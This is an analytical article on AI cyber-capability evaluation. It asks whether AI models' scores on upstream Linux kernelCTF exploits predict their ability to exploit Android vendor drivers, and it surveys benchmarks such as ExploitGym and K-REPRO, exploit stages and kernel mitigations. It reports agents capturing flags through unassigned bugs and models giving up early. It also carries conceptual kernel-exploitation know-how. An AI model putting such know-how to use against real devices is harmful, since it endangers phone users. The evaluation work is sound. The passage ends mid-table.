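# Does AI skill at upstream kernelCTF exploits predict skill at vendor driver exploits?

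## What is a kernelCTF exploit, and how does a vendor driver exploit differ?

kernelCTF is a programme in which Google pays security researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on machines from cloud servers to Android phones. Google requires the winners to publish their exploits, and researchers who measure the hacking ability of AI models have turned the published entries into tests. A vendor driver exploit goes after other code: the software that chip makers and phone makers add to the kernel to run their own hardware and features. Either attack, if it works, can end in full control of the machine. But tests built on kernelCTF measure only the first kind, while many real attacks on phones are of the second.

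### From a bug to root

The kernel manages memory, files, network connections and hardware for every other program. An ordinary program has limited rights and must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, for almost anything outside its own memory. The kernel has no such limits. Privilege escalation means going from limited rights to unlimited ones, which on Linux belong to an account named root. The Linux kernel is monolithic, meaning that its parts run together with full rights, so any part can give an attacker a way in. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) points out that a single bug can therefore compromise the whole system.

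Most of the bugs that matter here are memory errors. The kernel allocates small blocks for its data structures from a pool called the kernel heap, or slab, and reuses each block when it has finished with the structure stored there. A use-after-free is a bug in which code keeps using a block after the kernel has taken it back. By then the block may contain different data, possibly chosen by an attacker. SecurityWeek describes one such bug, which the firm Nebula Security used in a kernelCTF entry. The programmers had written a cleanup function as if it would always clean up after the running task. It sometimes cleaned up after a sleeping task instead, and the kernel reused memory to which a task still held a pointer. The other common error is the out-of-bounds write, in which code writes past the end of its block into adjacent memory.

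Triggering such a bug usually only crashes the kernel. An input that does this is called a proof of concept, or PoC. To get root, an attacker must then gain a series of primitives, which are controlled abilities such as reading or writing memory of the attacker's choice. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as a progression from a weak initial flaw through increasingly strong primitives to a concrete breach. In a typical heap exploit, the attacker gets chosen data into the freed block and so gains influence over one structure. That may be enough to learn where things are in memory, and later to read or write at will. The attacker can then raise a process's privileges to root or make the kernel run instructions it should not run. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which introduces the KEX-bench test for AI agents, treats four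 primitives as the main effects that Linux exploits need: an information leak, control over the next instruction, heap reads and heap writes.

A mitigation is a defence that makes some part of this harder without fixing the bug. KASLR, one of the oldest, loads the kernel at a random address at each boot, so an attacker who wants to use a known piece of kernel code must first find its address. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that the kernel jumps only to permitted places. Other mitigations spread heap blocks randomly across several pools, so the attacker's data lands in the right block only by chance.

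### How kernelCTF works

CTF stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which entrants prove they have broken into a machine by retrieving a secret, the flag, from it. Google began paying for kernel exploits in 2020 under a related programme, kCTF, which it had set up to test its cloud service. It raised the top reward in stages to about $133,000, and in June 2023 it moved the kernel entries into a separate programme, kernelCTF, partly to see whether skilled attackers could get round the new mitigations it had built.

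Google offers three targets. The first is the latest long-term support (LTS) release of Linux. The second is a set of kernels from Google's Container-Optimized OS (COS), which its cloud service uses. The third, the mitigation target, is a kernel that Google updates less often and hardens with its experimental defences. Because this kernel is older, more bugs that were patched in newer versions still work on it, so the main difficulty is beating the defences rather than finding a bug.

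An entry counts only if the researcher captures the flag and is the first to do so with that vulnerability on that target. The bug may be undisclosed or already have a patch. On the mitigation target, the exploit must clearly bypass the defences and succeed in at least 70% of runs. On the LTS target, Google pays a bonus for exploits that succeed in 90% of runs and another for exploits that don't use unprivileged user namespaces. This Linux feature gives an ordinary process extra rights inside a private environment, which exposes more kernel code to it. Google pays a third bonus for bugs that were unknown at the time of entry.

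This version of the rules dates from the time of Linux 6.1, and the targets have since changed. The CyberSec Guru's *Bad Epoll* describes an entry against Linux 6.12.67. The pay scale seems to have changed less. Nebula Security received $92,337, which is exactly the sum of the old base reward for the LTS target ($21,337), its three bonuses ($10,000, $20,000 and $20,000) and the old $21,000 for COS.

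kernelCTF is useful to AI researchers because it gives them bugs that people have already exploited, along with documented solutions. Entrants submit their source code, a description of the bug and its cause, and a commented explanation of how each exploit primitive leads to the next and which kernel structures are involved. Google pays only once the exploit is public, and it recommends publishing 30 days after the vulnerability is disclosed. Wang and colleagues used kernelCTF and syzbot, an automated bug finder, as sources for the 193 Linux tasks in ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent receives an input that triggers a bug and must turn it into an exploit that captures a flag. Some current models succeed on a minority of the tasks. Pu and colleagues used only kernelCTF, for the easier task of producing a PoC from a patch.

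The corpus is narrow. Pu and colleagues started with all 116 cases released before 24 November 2025 and kept the 100 that had a fix in the upstream kernel (the publicly maintained mainline source code) and would start in their test machine.

| Part of the kernel | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Networking, other than netfilter | 50 |
| netfilter (packet filtering) | 34 |
| BPF (small programs that run inside the kernel) | 7 |
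| All other parts | 9 |

Of the same 100 bugs, 82 were use-after-frees or double frees (where code frees the same memory twice). Another 16 were out-of-bounds accesses. *from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF* (u1f383, 2025) reports that many of the bugs exploited since the end of 2024 came from the networking code's packet scheduler and often followed similar patterns.

The mix of bugs reflects which parts of a server kernel Google leaves within an attacker's reach, as well as which parts are weak. In the year before June 2023, 60% of entries to the older programme exploited io_uring, a fairly new interface for fast input and output. Google then restricted io_uring in its products and, under the later rules, disables it on the LTS target.

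Both research teams and KEX-bench test exploits by running the vulnerable kernels in virtual machines, simulated computers that an agent can crash and restart repeatedly. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Networking code works in a virtual machine much as it does on a real server, but the machine has no counterpart to a phone's graphics unit.

### Vendor drivers and who can reach them

A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a particular piece of hardware. On a phone, most of that hardware sits on one chip, the system on a chip (SoC). A company such as Qualcomm or MediaTek designs the SoC, and an OEM, the company that sells the phone, builds it into its product. *The Doom of Device Drivers*, by Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, explains that phones with Linux 5.10 or later must ship a core kernel that Google builds and maintains. Chip makers and OEMs supply their own code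 as separate modules, which the phone loads when it starts. A modern Android phone therefore contains both kinds of target, a core that descends from the upstream kernel and vendor code that differs from one phone to the next.

Graphics drivers are the best-known vendor drivers. Four companies supply the GPUs for the whole Android market: Arm (Mali), Qualcomm (Adreno), Samsung (Xclipse) and Imagination Technologies (PowerVR). One bug can therefore affect many phones. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) puts Mali's share at about 45% of Android devices.

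The SoC also has specialised units for video, images, neural networks and signal processing, such as Qualcomm's signal processor and MediaTek's JPEG decoder, and each needs a driver. The last group is drivers that OEMs add for their own features, such as logging or performance monitoring. Chip makers and OEMs are not always separate companies, since Samsung is both.

Android blocks ordinary apps from using most drivers directly. A program communicates with a driver through a special file, and access to that file is controlled by Linux file permissions and by SELinux, a stricter system that forbids anything its policy does not explicitly allow. Under that policy, apps from the Play Store run in a category named untrusted. The restriction matters little for many kinds of hardware, because a more privileged system service can operate the device for the app.

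Graphics is the main exception, because nearly every app has to draw on the screen many times a second, and sending each piece of work through a separate service would be slow. Instead, the app loads the graphics supplier's library, called the user-mode driver, which passes commands directly to the driver in the kernel. According to Google, exploits of graphics drivers mainly target this interface. In 2025 Google and Arm began blocking apps on Mali phones from driver commands that serve only debugging, profiling or outdated software. The commands that apps need for normal drawing had to stay available.

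Maar and colleagues looked for other drivers that apps can reach by extracting the access rules from 493 firmware images of 131 recent phones by seven OEMs. A test app on 15 phones gave matching results. Apart from graphics drivers, they found 11 drivers that an untrusted app could reach on at least some models. The most widespread was Qualcomm's signal processor driver, which apps could reach on 40% to 83% of phones, depending on the OEM. For some of these drivers, the access rules don't let an app open the file itself, but a more privileged process can legitimately open it and pass it to the app.

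The team then searched public code histories and bug reports for seven of the 11 drivers and found 50 vulnerabilities from about four years. Sixteen were use-after-frees or double frees, and nine were out-of-bounds writes. Use-after-frees make up a much smaller share of this list than of the kernelCTF corpus, but the two counts are hardly comparable because every kernelCTF bug has a working exploit, while this list includes bugs that only leak information or cause crashes. Many of the 50 were n-days, which are flaws with a known fix that had not yet reached phones in use. In December 2024, 59.1% of the phones in the sample were vulnerable to at least one that the researchers rated highly critical.

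### What attackers use

Older attacks on Android often needed an intermediate step between the browser and the kernel. In one from 2022, the attackers began in Chrome, took over a system service to gain more rights, and then reached a sound driver in the kernel. A flaw in the graphics driver lets attackers skip the intermediate step, because the browser already has access to that driver. Maar and colleagues cite Google's annual review for 2023, in which Google traced four of five device compromises to graphics drivers and one to the core kernel. That is a very small sample, and it includes only detected attacks.

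Google said in December 2025 that most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. This covers a longer period than the 2023 review, but it compares graphics drivers only with other drivers, not with the core kernel. The 2023 review is therefore still the better guide to how often attackers skip upstream code, though its evidence is thin.

On 2 March 2026, Google disclosed that a flaw in Qualcomm code, CVE-2026-21385, might be under "limited, targeted exploitation". According to Qualcomm's description, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Confirms CVE-2026-21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited* (2026), the code added user data to a buffer without checking that it would fit. Google's Android security team had reported the flaw on 18 December 2025, and Qualcomm told its customers on 2 February. The flaw affected more than 200 chipsets, according to Computer Weekly's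 *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*, which also notes that phone makers and mobile carriers decide when a fix reaches phones. On 3 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack and gave federal agencies three weeks to patch.

Neither company published details of the attacks, and it is unclear whether the flaw is in the Adreno driver itself. The Hacker News places it in Qualcomm's graphics component, while Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) places it in the display component. Both are vendor code. The same bulletin fixed 129 vulnerabilities, and by Help Net Security's count about 50 of them came from chip and component suppliers, including seven in PowerVR graphics and one in Mali. Some of the other supplier flaws concern modems, so the count of 50 is not limited to kernel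 drivers.

An evaluator who wants to know what an AI model could do to a phone is likely to have results on kernelCTF bugs, most of them in the networking code of a server kernel. The phone attacks that investigators have traced mostly exploited graphics drivers. How well do a model's results on kernelCTF bugs predict its ability to exploit those drivers?

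## What would it mean for one score to predict the other?

"Predict" can mean three things here, and evidence for one need not support the others. In rank prediction, an evaluator uses the upstream score to judge which of two models is better at exploiting vendor drivers. In level prediction, the evaluator uses it to estimate how often a model will succeed on vendor drivers. In reassurance, the evaluator infers that a model weak on upstream exploits is also weak on vendor drivers.

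The kind of prediction needed depends on the decision. An agency choosing which model to test first needs only rank prediction, while anyone estimating the danger to phones needs level prediction. A developer who skips driver tests because a model did badly on kernelCTF bugs is relying on reassurance, the assumption that a low kernelCTF score means a low driver score.

The invented figures below give three models' success rates on upstream bugs and three possible sets of results on drivers. Suppose the evaluator uses each model's upstream score as the forecast of its driver score.

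| | Upstream bugs | Drivers, case 1 | Drivers, case 2 | Drivers, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 37% | 5% |
| Model B | 35% | 60% | 39% | 20% |
| Model C | 2% | 30% | 3% | 1% |

In case 1, only rank prediction holds. The models keep their order, but model C, which almost never exploits an upstream bug, succeeds on three drivers in ten. A conversion rule could correct the levels, but finding it would require measuring driver scores. In case 2, every forecast is within four points and model C is weak on both targets, but rank prediction fails because A and B change places. In case 3, only reassurance holds.

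Real hacking tests have produced a mild version of case 1. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro on both. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, in the network attack. Someone who saw only the short-task results would have ranked the two open models correctly but overestimated how well both would do in the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios.

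### Exploitation as a series of stages

One way to see how the three kinds of prediction come apart is to divide an exploit into stages. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined a method that does this for AI agents in general. If an agent must pass every stage in order, its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it has passed the ones before:

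P(exploit) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

The next table applies this to one model and three bugs. One of the bugs is page-level, meaning it gives access to a whole physical page of memory instead of one small heap object. An attacker using it starts with more control and has fewer defences to beat. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Stage | Upstream heap bug | Vendor heap bug | Vendor page-level bug |
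|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the bug | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Understand the hardware | not needed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Debug on the device | not needed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain a strong primitive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Get past the mitigations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Full exploit** | **12%** | **2.4%** | **13%** |

The model that scores 12% upstream scores 2.4% on one driver bug and about 13% on another. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, it would score about 7.7%, and a different mix would change that score even if the model stayed the same. Predicting the level of the driver score therefore depends on which driver bugs the evaluator is interested in.

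Rank is easier to predict in this model. If all AI models have the same chances at the two extra stages, those stages multiply every heap-bug score by 0.2 and don't change the order. The order can change if AI models differ at a stage that kernelCTF doesn't include. Suppose a second AI model gains the primitive half the time, which raises its upstream score to 20%, but has only a 0.2 chance of understanding the hardware. It succeeds on the vendor heap bug 2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI model with the lower upstream score.

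A low upstream score stops being reassuring if the model is weak at a stage that the driver bug makes easy. If the first model's chance of gaining a primitive from a heap bug dropped to 0.03, its upstream score would fall to 1.2%. It would still exploit the page-level driver bug 13% of the time, because that bug doesn't require the same skill.

A pass/fail score doesn't show where a model got stuck. *ExploitBench* (2026) criticizes existing tests, including ExploitGym, for this. The ExploitBench test, which uses the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, scores 16 steps separately, from reaching the faulty code to full control. ExploitGym does give some information about one stage, getting past protections, because Wang and colleagues varied the protections on each task to isolate their effect.

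The product can also underestimate the real success rate. Højmark and colleagues compared estimates built up from stages with AI agents' real success rates on ten multi-step programming, logic and mathematics tasks. The estimates were good when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every stage in order. When only the final answer counted, as it does for an attacker, the estimates were consistently too low because agents found ways to skip a stage or take the stages in another order. For seven of the ten tasks, the real rate was outside the estimate's margin of error.

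Success at different stages may also have a shared cause. A model that understands a graphics unit well will probably debug its driver well too, so runs that pass the hardware stage should be more likely to pass the debugging stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which one hidden factor determines whether an agent passes both stages of a task or neither. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, the agent passes each stage 10% of the time when they are tested separately. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the agent finishes the whole task 10% of the time.

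### Why scores rise together

Even if upstream and driver scores were closely correlated across many models, that alone wouldn't mean that skill at one carries over to the other. Stronger models are better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests rise together.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this regularity in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to merge about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber-ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits for known flaws. Epoch's descriptions of the benchmarks mention the Linux kernel only for ExploitGym, and never mention vendor drivers.

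The method comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch picks the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. The present version, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documents, adds 34 cyber benchmarks to Epoch's general collection and fits them all together. Epoch then fixes the benchmarks' values and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

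In June 2026, the index put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Once several models have taken a benchmark, the formula gives an expected score on it for any other model in the index. This is level prediction, and it can work well for ordinary tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on each of six general benchmarks from a single measure of ability drawn from the other five, with a typical error of about seven percentage points. But fitting the curve required some models' scores on the target benchmark, and an evaluator would likewise need some models' scores on vendor driver exploits.

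If kernelCTF results carry specific information about skill at driver exploits, they should predict driver scores better than an index of general ability does. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation between two tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different fields. A correlation of 0.7 between upstream and driver scores would therefore be unremarkable, and a decisive experiment would have to hold general ability constant.

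That may be a hard standard to meet. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used other benchmarks to predict models' scores on four tests of professional and agentic work. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Splitting them into several abilities raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some statistical methods. The tests were not about hacking, but the results suggest that specific skills may add only a little to what general ability already predicts.

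How far to trust general ability on an unfamiliar target depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and improve together only because developers work on all of them. The analysis found one dominant dimension, which accounted for about half the variance, and a much weaker one that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks and less good at vision and mathematics. It presents this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

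If the deep view is right, a model that gets better at exploiting kernelCTF bugs should also get better at exploiting driver bugs. Under the contingent view, training a model on published kernelCTF exploits could raise its upstream score with little effect on its driver score.

### Floors, ceilings and narrow ranges

Some correlations are misleading because of the tests or the choice of models. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most models score close to zero. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, models far below a benchmark's difficulty all get nearly the same score. Suppose a test has 50 driver bugs and a model gets one try at each. A model with a true success rate of 2.4% has a 30% chance of scoring zero, and one with a rate of 1% has a 60% chance. The two will often tie, although one is more than twice as good. If most models score zero on both upstream and driver tests,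 any correlation depends on the few models that don't.

The same thing happens at the top of the scale. According to Epoch AI, newer and harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, showed a gap in hacking ability between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Some people had concluded that the two were equally good, partly because they were looking at benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. The highest achievable score can be well under 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's bugs allow an attacker to run code at all, even with standard mitigations off, so Epoch treats 65% as the maximum score.

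The correlation also depends on which models are sampled. Among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children know more words because they are older, but the link almost vanishes among ten-year-olds alone. Release date has the same effect on AI models, and in Zhu's data it accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 would produce a high correlation between nearly any two tests.

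Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time. This removes much of the effect of release date but introduces a problem called restricted range. When models are nearly equal in ability, luck on a few tasks can decide their order, and a real link between two skills may look weak or absent. Testing each model on more tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but working exploits for vendor drivers take a lot of effort to collect and test, so a small study could easily miss a real link.

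### What a low score can rule out

People usually take reassurance from scores near zero, where tests are least informative. Even a model that fails on all 50 driver bugs could have a true success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can try more than once.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries an agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing a four-stage task might exceed 1%. In testing, the agent had failed all ten tries at every stage, starting each try from a prepared position. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 185 tries, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps the stages it has passed, the limit is 10. An AI agent developing an exploit can save its notes and working code, so it is usually closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in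 real use than it was in the test. A developer who infers from failures on kernelCTF bugs that an agent is weak on drivers has to assume that it is also no more likely to pass a stage on a driver.

A low score may also reflect the evaluator's limit on how much computing power the agent can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such a limit changes an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

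Low scores can also go out of date quickly, because gains at each stage multiply. A model with a 50% chance at each of five stages finishes 3% of the time; at 80% per stage, it finishes 33% of the time. In AISI's 32-step network attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model tested by July 2026. It then failed every run on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that AISI reported on in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved that network in every run they completed. Success rates could no longer distinguish those two models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 43. The models faced no human defenders and had their safeguards switched off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI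 still called the results a conservative estimate of what the two can do.

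## How well do AI models exploit upstream kernel bugs?

Much of the evidence comes from ExploitGym, a benchmark Wang and colleagues released in May 2026. Of its 898 tasks, 520 target ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 target V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 target the Linux kernel. The same models attempted all three groups under the same rules, so the results also show how well a score on one kind of target predicts a score on another.

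### The kernel tasks in ExploitGym

For each kernel task, the agent receives the vulnerable kernel's source code and build settings, the compiled kernel, a short description of the bug and a program that triggers it, but not the patch. For kernelCTF bugs, the researchers made the trigger program by cutting the winner's exploit down to the part that triggers the bug, and they removed exploitation details from the description. For syzbot bugs, they used the trigger attached to the bug report. The agent therefore starts with the first stage of the exploit, triggering the bug, already done.

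Inside the virtual machine, the agent's code runs in a sandbox with few privileges. The agent can make any number of attempts within the time limit. The flag is on a disk that a program can read only after escaping the sandbox and gaining real root privileges.

Capturing the flag does not by itself count as success, because agents often exploit a different bug from the assigned one. Over the whole benchmark, 90 of the 210 flags captured by GPT-5.5 and 69 of the 226 captured by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came through other bugs. A second AI agent therefore reads the record of each run and rejects exploits that used another bug or copied a known public exploit. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Requiring the assigned bug makes the comparison between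 models fair, but an attacker could use any bug that worked.

In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt per task. The companies' safety filters were off, as were the mitigations that the benchmark can turn on or off. The last column of the table shows how many of its solved kernel tasks each model solved again in a rerun with those mitigations on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All tasks (898) | Kernel, mitigations on |
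|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the kernel bugs and Mythos Preview 6%. No other model exploited more than one.

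With the mitigations enabled, both leading models lost most of their successes. The only two kernel mitigations are KASLR and a ban on the user namespaces that let an ordinary process reach extra kernel code. The ban can make a bug unreachable, so some of the lost tasks may have become impossible for anyone.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why kernels are hard to exploit. All programs on a machine share one kernel heap, so unrelated activity disturbs the arrangement of blocks an attacker is trying to set up. Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a certain way, and the attacker cannot fully control the timing. A different kernel version or build setting may require a different exploit. Debugging is difficult because observing a running kernel requires a special setup and a crash leaves little information.

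Some of the low scores have other causes. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records show that it often decided early that a bug could not be exploited and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even with the filters off. The two-hour scores also understate Mythos Preview, the stronger model, by more than Opus 4.6. In six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 found nearly all its exploits within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. A zero in the kernel column could mean that the model tried and failed, refused, or stopped early, and readers need to know which before they can take reassurance from it.

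### A different leader on the kernel

Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 overall, on ordinary programs, and on V8, but worse on the kernel. An evaluator who saw only the V8 results or the overall score would have wrongly concluded that Mythos Preview was better at attacking the kernel.

A second benchmark, *ExploitBench*, confirms the V8 half of this reversal. It tests agents on 41 V8 bugs with all of the engine's normal defences on. The agent gets the patch but no program that triggers the bug, and it has up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only when run in OpenAI's own command-line tool. The gap is similar in ExploitGym with V8's defences on, where Mythos Preview had 17 successes and GPT-5.5 had 3.

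The kernel result is less certain. GPT-5.5 still led with mitigations on, but by 8 tasks to 3. Even the wider gap of 22 to 12 would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally good at kernel bugs and their results were independent. The set-ups also differed a little, since each model worked in its own company's coding tool and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. These differences could explain why the lead changed hands only if one of them helped GPT-5.5, or hindered Mythos Preview, on kernels in particular. GPT-5.5 was probably better at attacking kernels, but a rerun could overturn that conclusion.

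Scores on other targets more clearly fail to predict how many kernel bugs a model will exploit. GPT-5.4 solved a little over half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 on both ordinary programs and V8. At that ratio it would have exploited about 12 kernel bugs, but it exploited only one. Kernel exploitation seems to require a threshold of skill that GPT-5.4 had not reached, despite its respectable scores elsewhere.

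The two best models on V8 were also the only two with more than one kernel exploit, so the coarse ranking was the same on both. One would expect this if general ability separates strong models from weak ones, while more specific skills decide the order among the strong. The solved tasks also fit this explanation. Across the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, but Mythos Preview solved another 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not.

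None of these tasks involves a vendor driver, and Wang and colleagues list Android among the targets ExploitGym leaves out. A driver has more in common with the upstream kernel than V8 does, so a kernel score may well predict driver skill better than a V8 score predicts kernel skill. But the reversal shows that two leading models can swap ranks between targets even when the task, rules and time limit stay the same.

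### Crashes are much easier than exploits

AI has succeeded much more often at the easier task of using kernelCTF bugs to crash the kernel. Pu and colleagues built an agent called K-REPRO, gave it the patches for their 100 kernelCTF bugs, and had it write programs that crash the unpatched kernels. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 bugs in the first run and 52 in the second. Further attempts at the remaining bugs brought the total to 64. Each attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average.

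A crash of this kind is only the first step in an exploit. The researchers also made crashes easier to get by compiling the kernels with a detector that reports memory corruption as soon as it happens, whereas an attacker has to keep the kernel running after corrupting its memory. In ExploitGym, which gives the agent the crash, GPT-5.4 completed one kernel exploit in 193 tries, even though it is newer than the model that crashed more than half of the kernelCTF bugs. Similarly, the eight publicly available models in ExploitBench routinely triggered crashes in V8, but between them they achieved code execution on only one bug. K-REPRO's 56% is therefore a very poor estimate of how often models exploit kernel bugs.

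K-REPRO is more useful for showing which bugs are hard at this first stage. The agent crashed the kernel with 29% of the race conditions and 64% of the other bugs. Among those other bugs, it succeeded on 13 of 15 out-of-bounds bugs but only 36 of 60 use-after-frees and double frees, where it had to work out when the kernel creates and releases each object. Its success rate did not clearly differ between parts of the kernel.

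Without a debugger, the agent succeeded on one fewer bug. Without the programmers' notes explaining each patch, its success rate fell from 56% to 39%. The researchers also studied 13 bugs that the agent never triggered in any set-up, and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one of those cases, the patch and its note mentioned one kind of object, and the agent kept trying to corrupt that object even though the flaw affected a related one. A debugger did little to correct such mistakes, because the agent mostly used it to confirm what it already believed.

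The success rate again depended on the choice of bugs. On 85 bugs that syzbot had found, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time. Automated tools like syzbot tend to miss bugs that depend on delicate timing, which are common in kernelCTF. ExploitGym includes bugs from both syzbot and kernelCTF, and its results do not show how many of GPT-5.5's 22 kernel exploits came from each, so its kernel score is not strictly a kernelCTF score.

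### Where human experts stepped in

People who have built kernel exploits with AI can describe what holds an agent up in more detail than a pass/fail score provides. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe finding and exploiting a flaw in the kernel's networking code with help from Claude Opus 4.6, which won them $10,000 from kernelCTF.

The flaw was a race condition that had survived four years of automated testing and code review. AI did much of the early work. It picked out related functions for an automated tester to concentrate on, and when the tester produced a crash with no obvious cause, the agent failed many times before explaining it, which took several hours but no human effort.

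The agent did less well at writing the exploit, even though the team had given it a collection of public and private techniques. The bug made the kernel free the same memory twice, and a built-in check detected the second free and killed the attacking process before it could put its own data in the freed block. The agent tried for two days to get around this and failed. A human expert then saw that an unrelated part of the networking code could delay the second free, which left enough time to reclaim the block.

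The experts also had to correct the agent's choice of heap objects. To fill a freed block, an attacker needs an object that the kernel allocates from the same pool. The agent tried two well-known kinds of object that the kernel now allocates from other pools, so neither could fill the block. It discovered this only by running into errors, whereas a trained person could have ruled both out in advance. After the experts explained the state of the heap and named a suitable object, the agent completed the remaining steps to code execution, with KASLR and other defences on.

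STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, published in July 2026, gives a similar account. An intern at the security firm describes an exploit for a use-after-free in the kernel's packet scheduler, built for a hacking contest with a Linux desktop as the target. AI found the bug with little guidance, helped produce the first crash and helped cut the time needed to win the race from more than 15 minutes to about 5 seconds. The finished exploit worked in ten runs out of ten. But the intern found that the AI sometimes reasoned poorly and had clear blind spots, so the fine-tuning still depended on human judgement. The exploit also relied on details of one kernel build and would have needed adjusting for others. Another researcher had reported the same bug two days before the contest, which did not surprise the intern, given how easily AI had found it.

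Both accounts are single cases reported by the people involved, and neither compares the results with working without AI. In both, AI was better at finding and triggering bugs than at turning them into reliable control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested on widely used, well-defended software. The model found real memory errors and in some cases gained controlled primitives, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn crashes into primitives.

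The accounts are weaker evidence about newer models. Opus 4.6, the model that needed correcting, exploited only one kernel bug in ExploitGym, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. By September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had a model that did better at this stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, expert testers found that the model could take over hardened browsers through previously unknown bugs and write privilege-escalation exploits for hardened operating systems. OpenAI does not name the operating systems.

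### Scores since May 2026

Overall ExploitGym scores have risen quickly. With the two-hour limit per task that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9%, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5. The 33.7% often quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (9 July 2026), and is the result with six hours per task. Comparing it with the older two-hour scores would mix the effect of a better model with that of a longer run.

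The September launch page for GPT-6 Astra has newer figures.

| Model | ExploitGym, all tasks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
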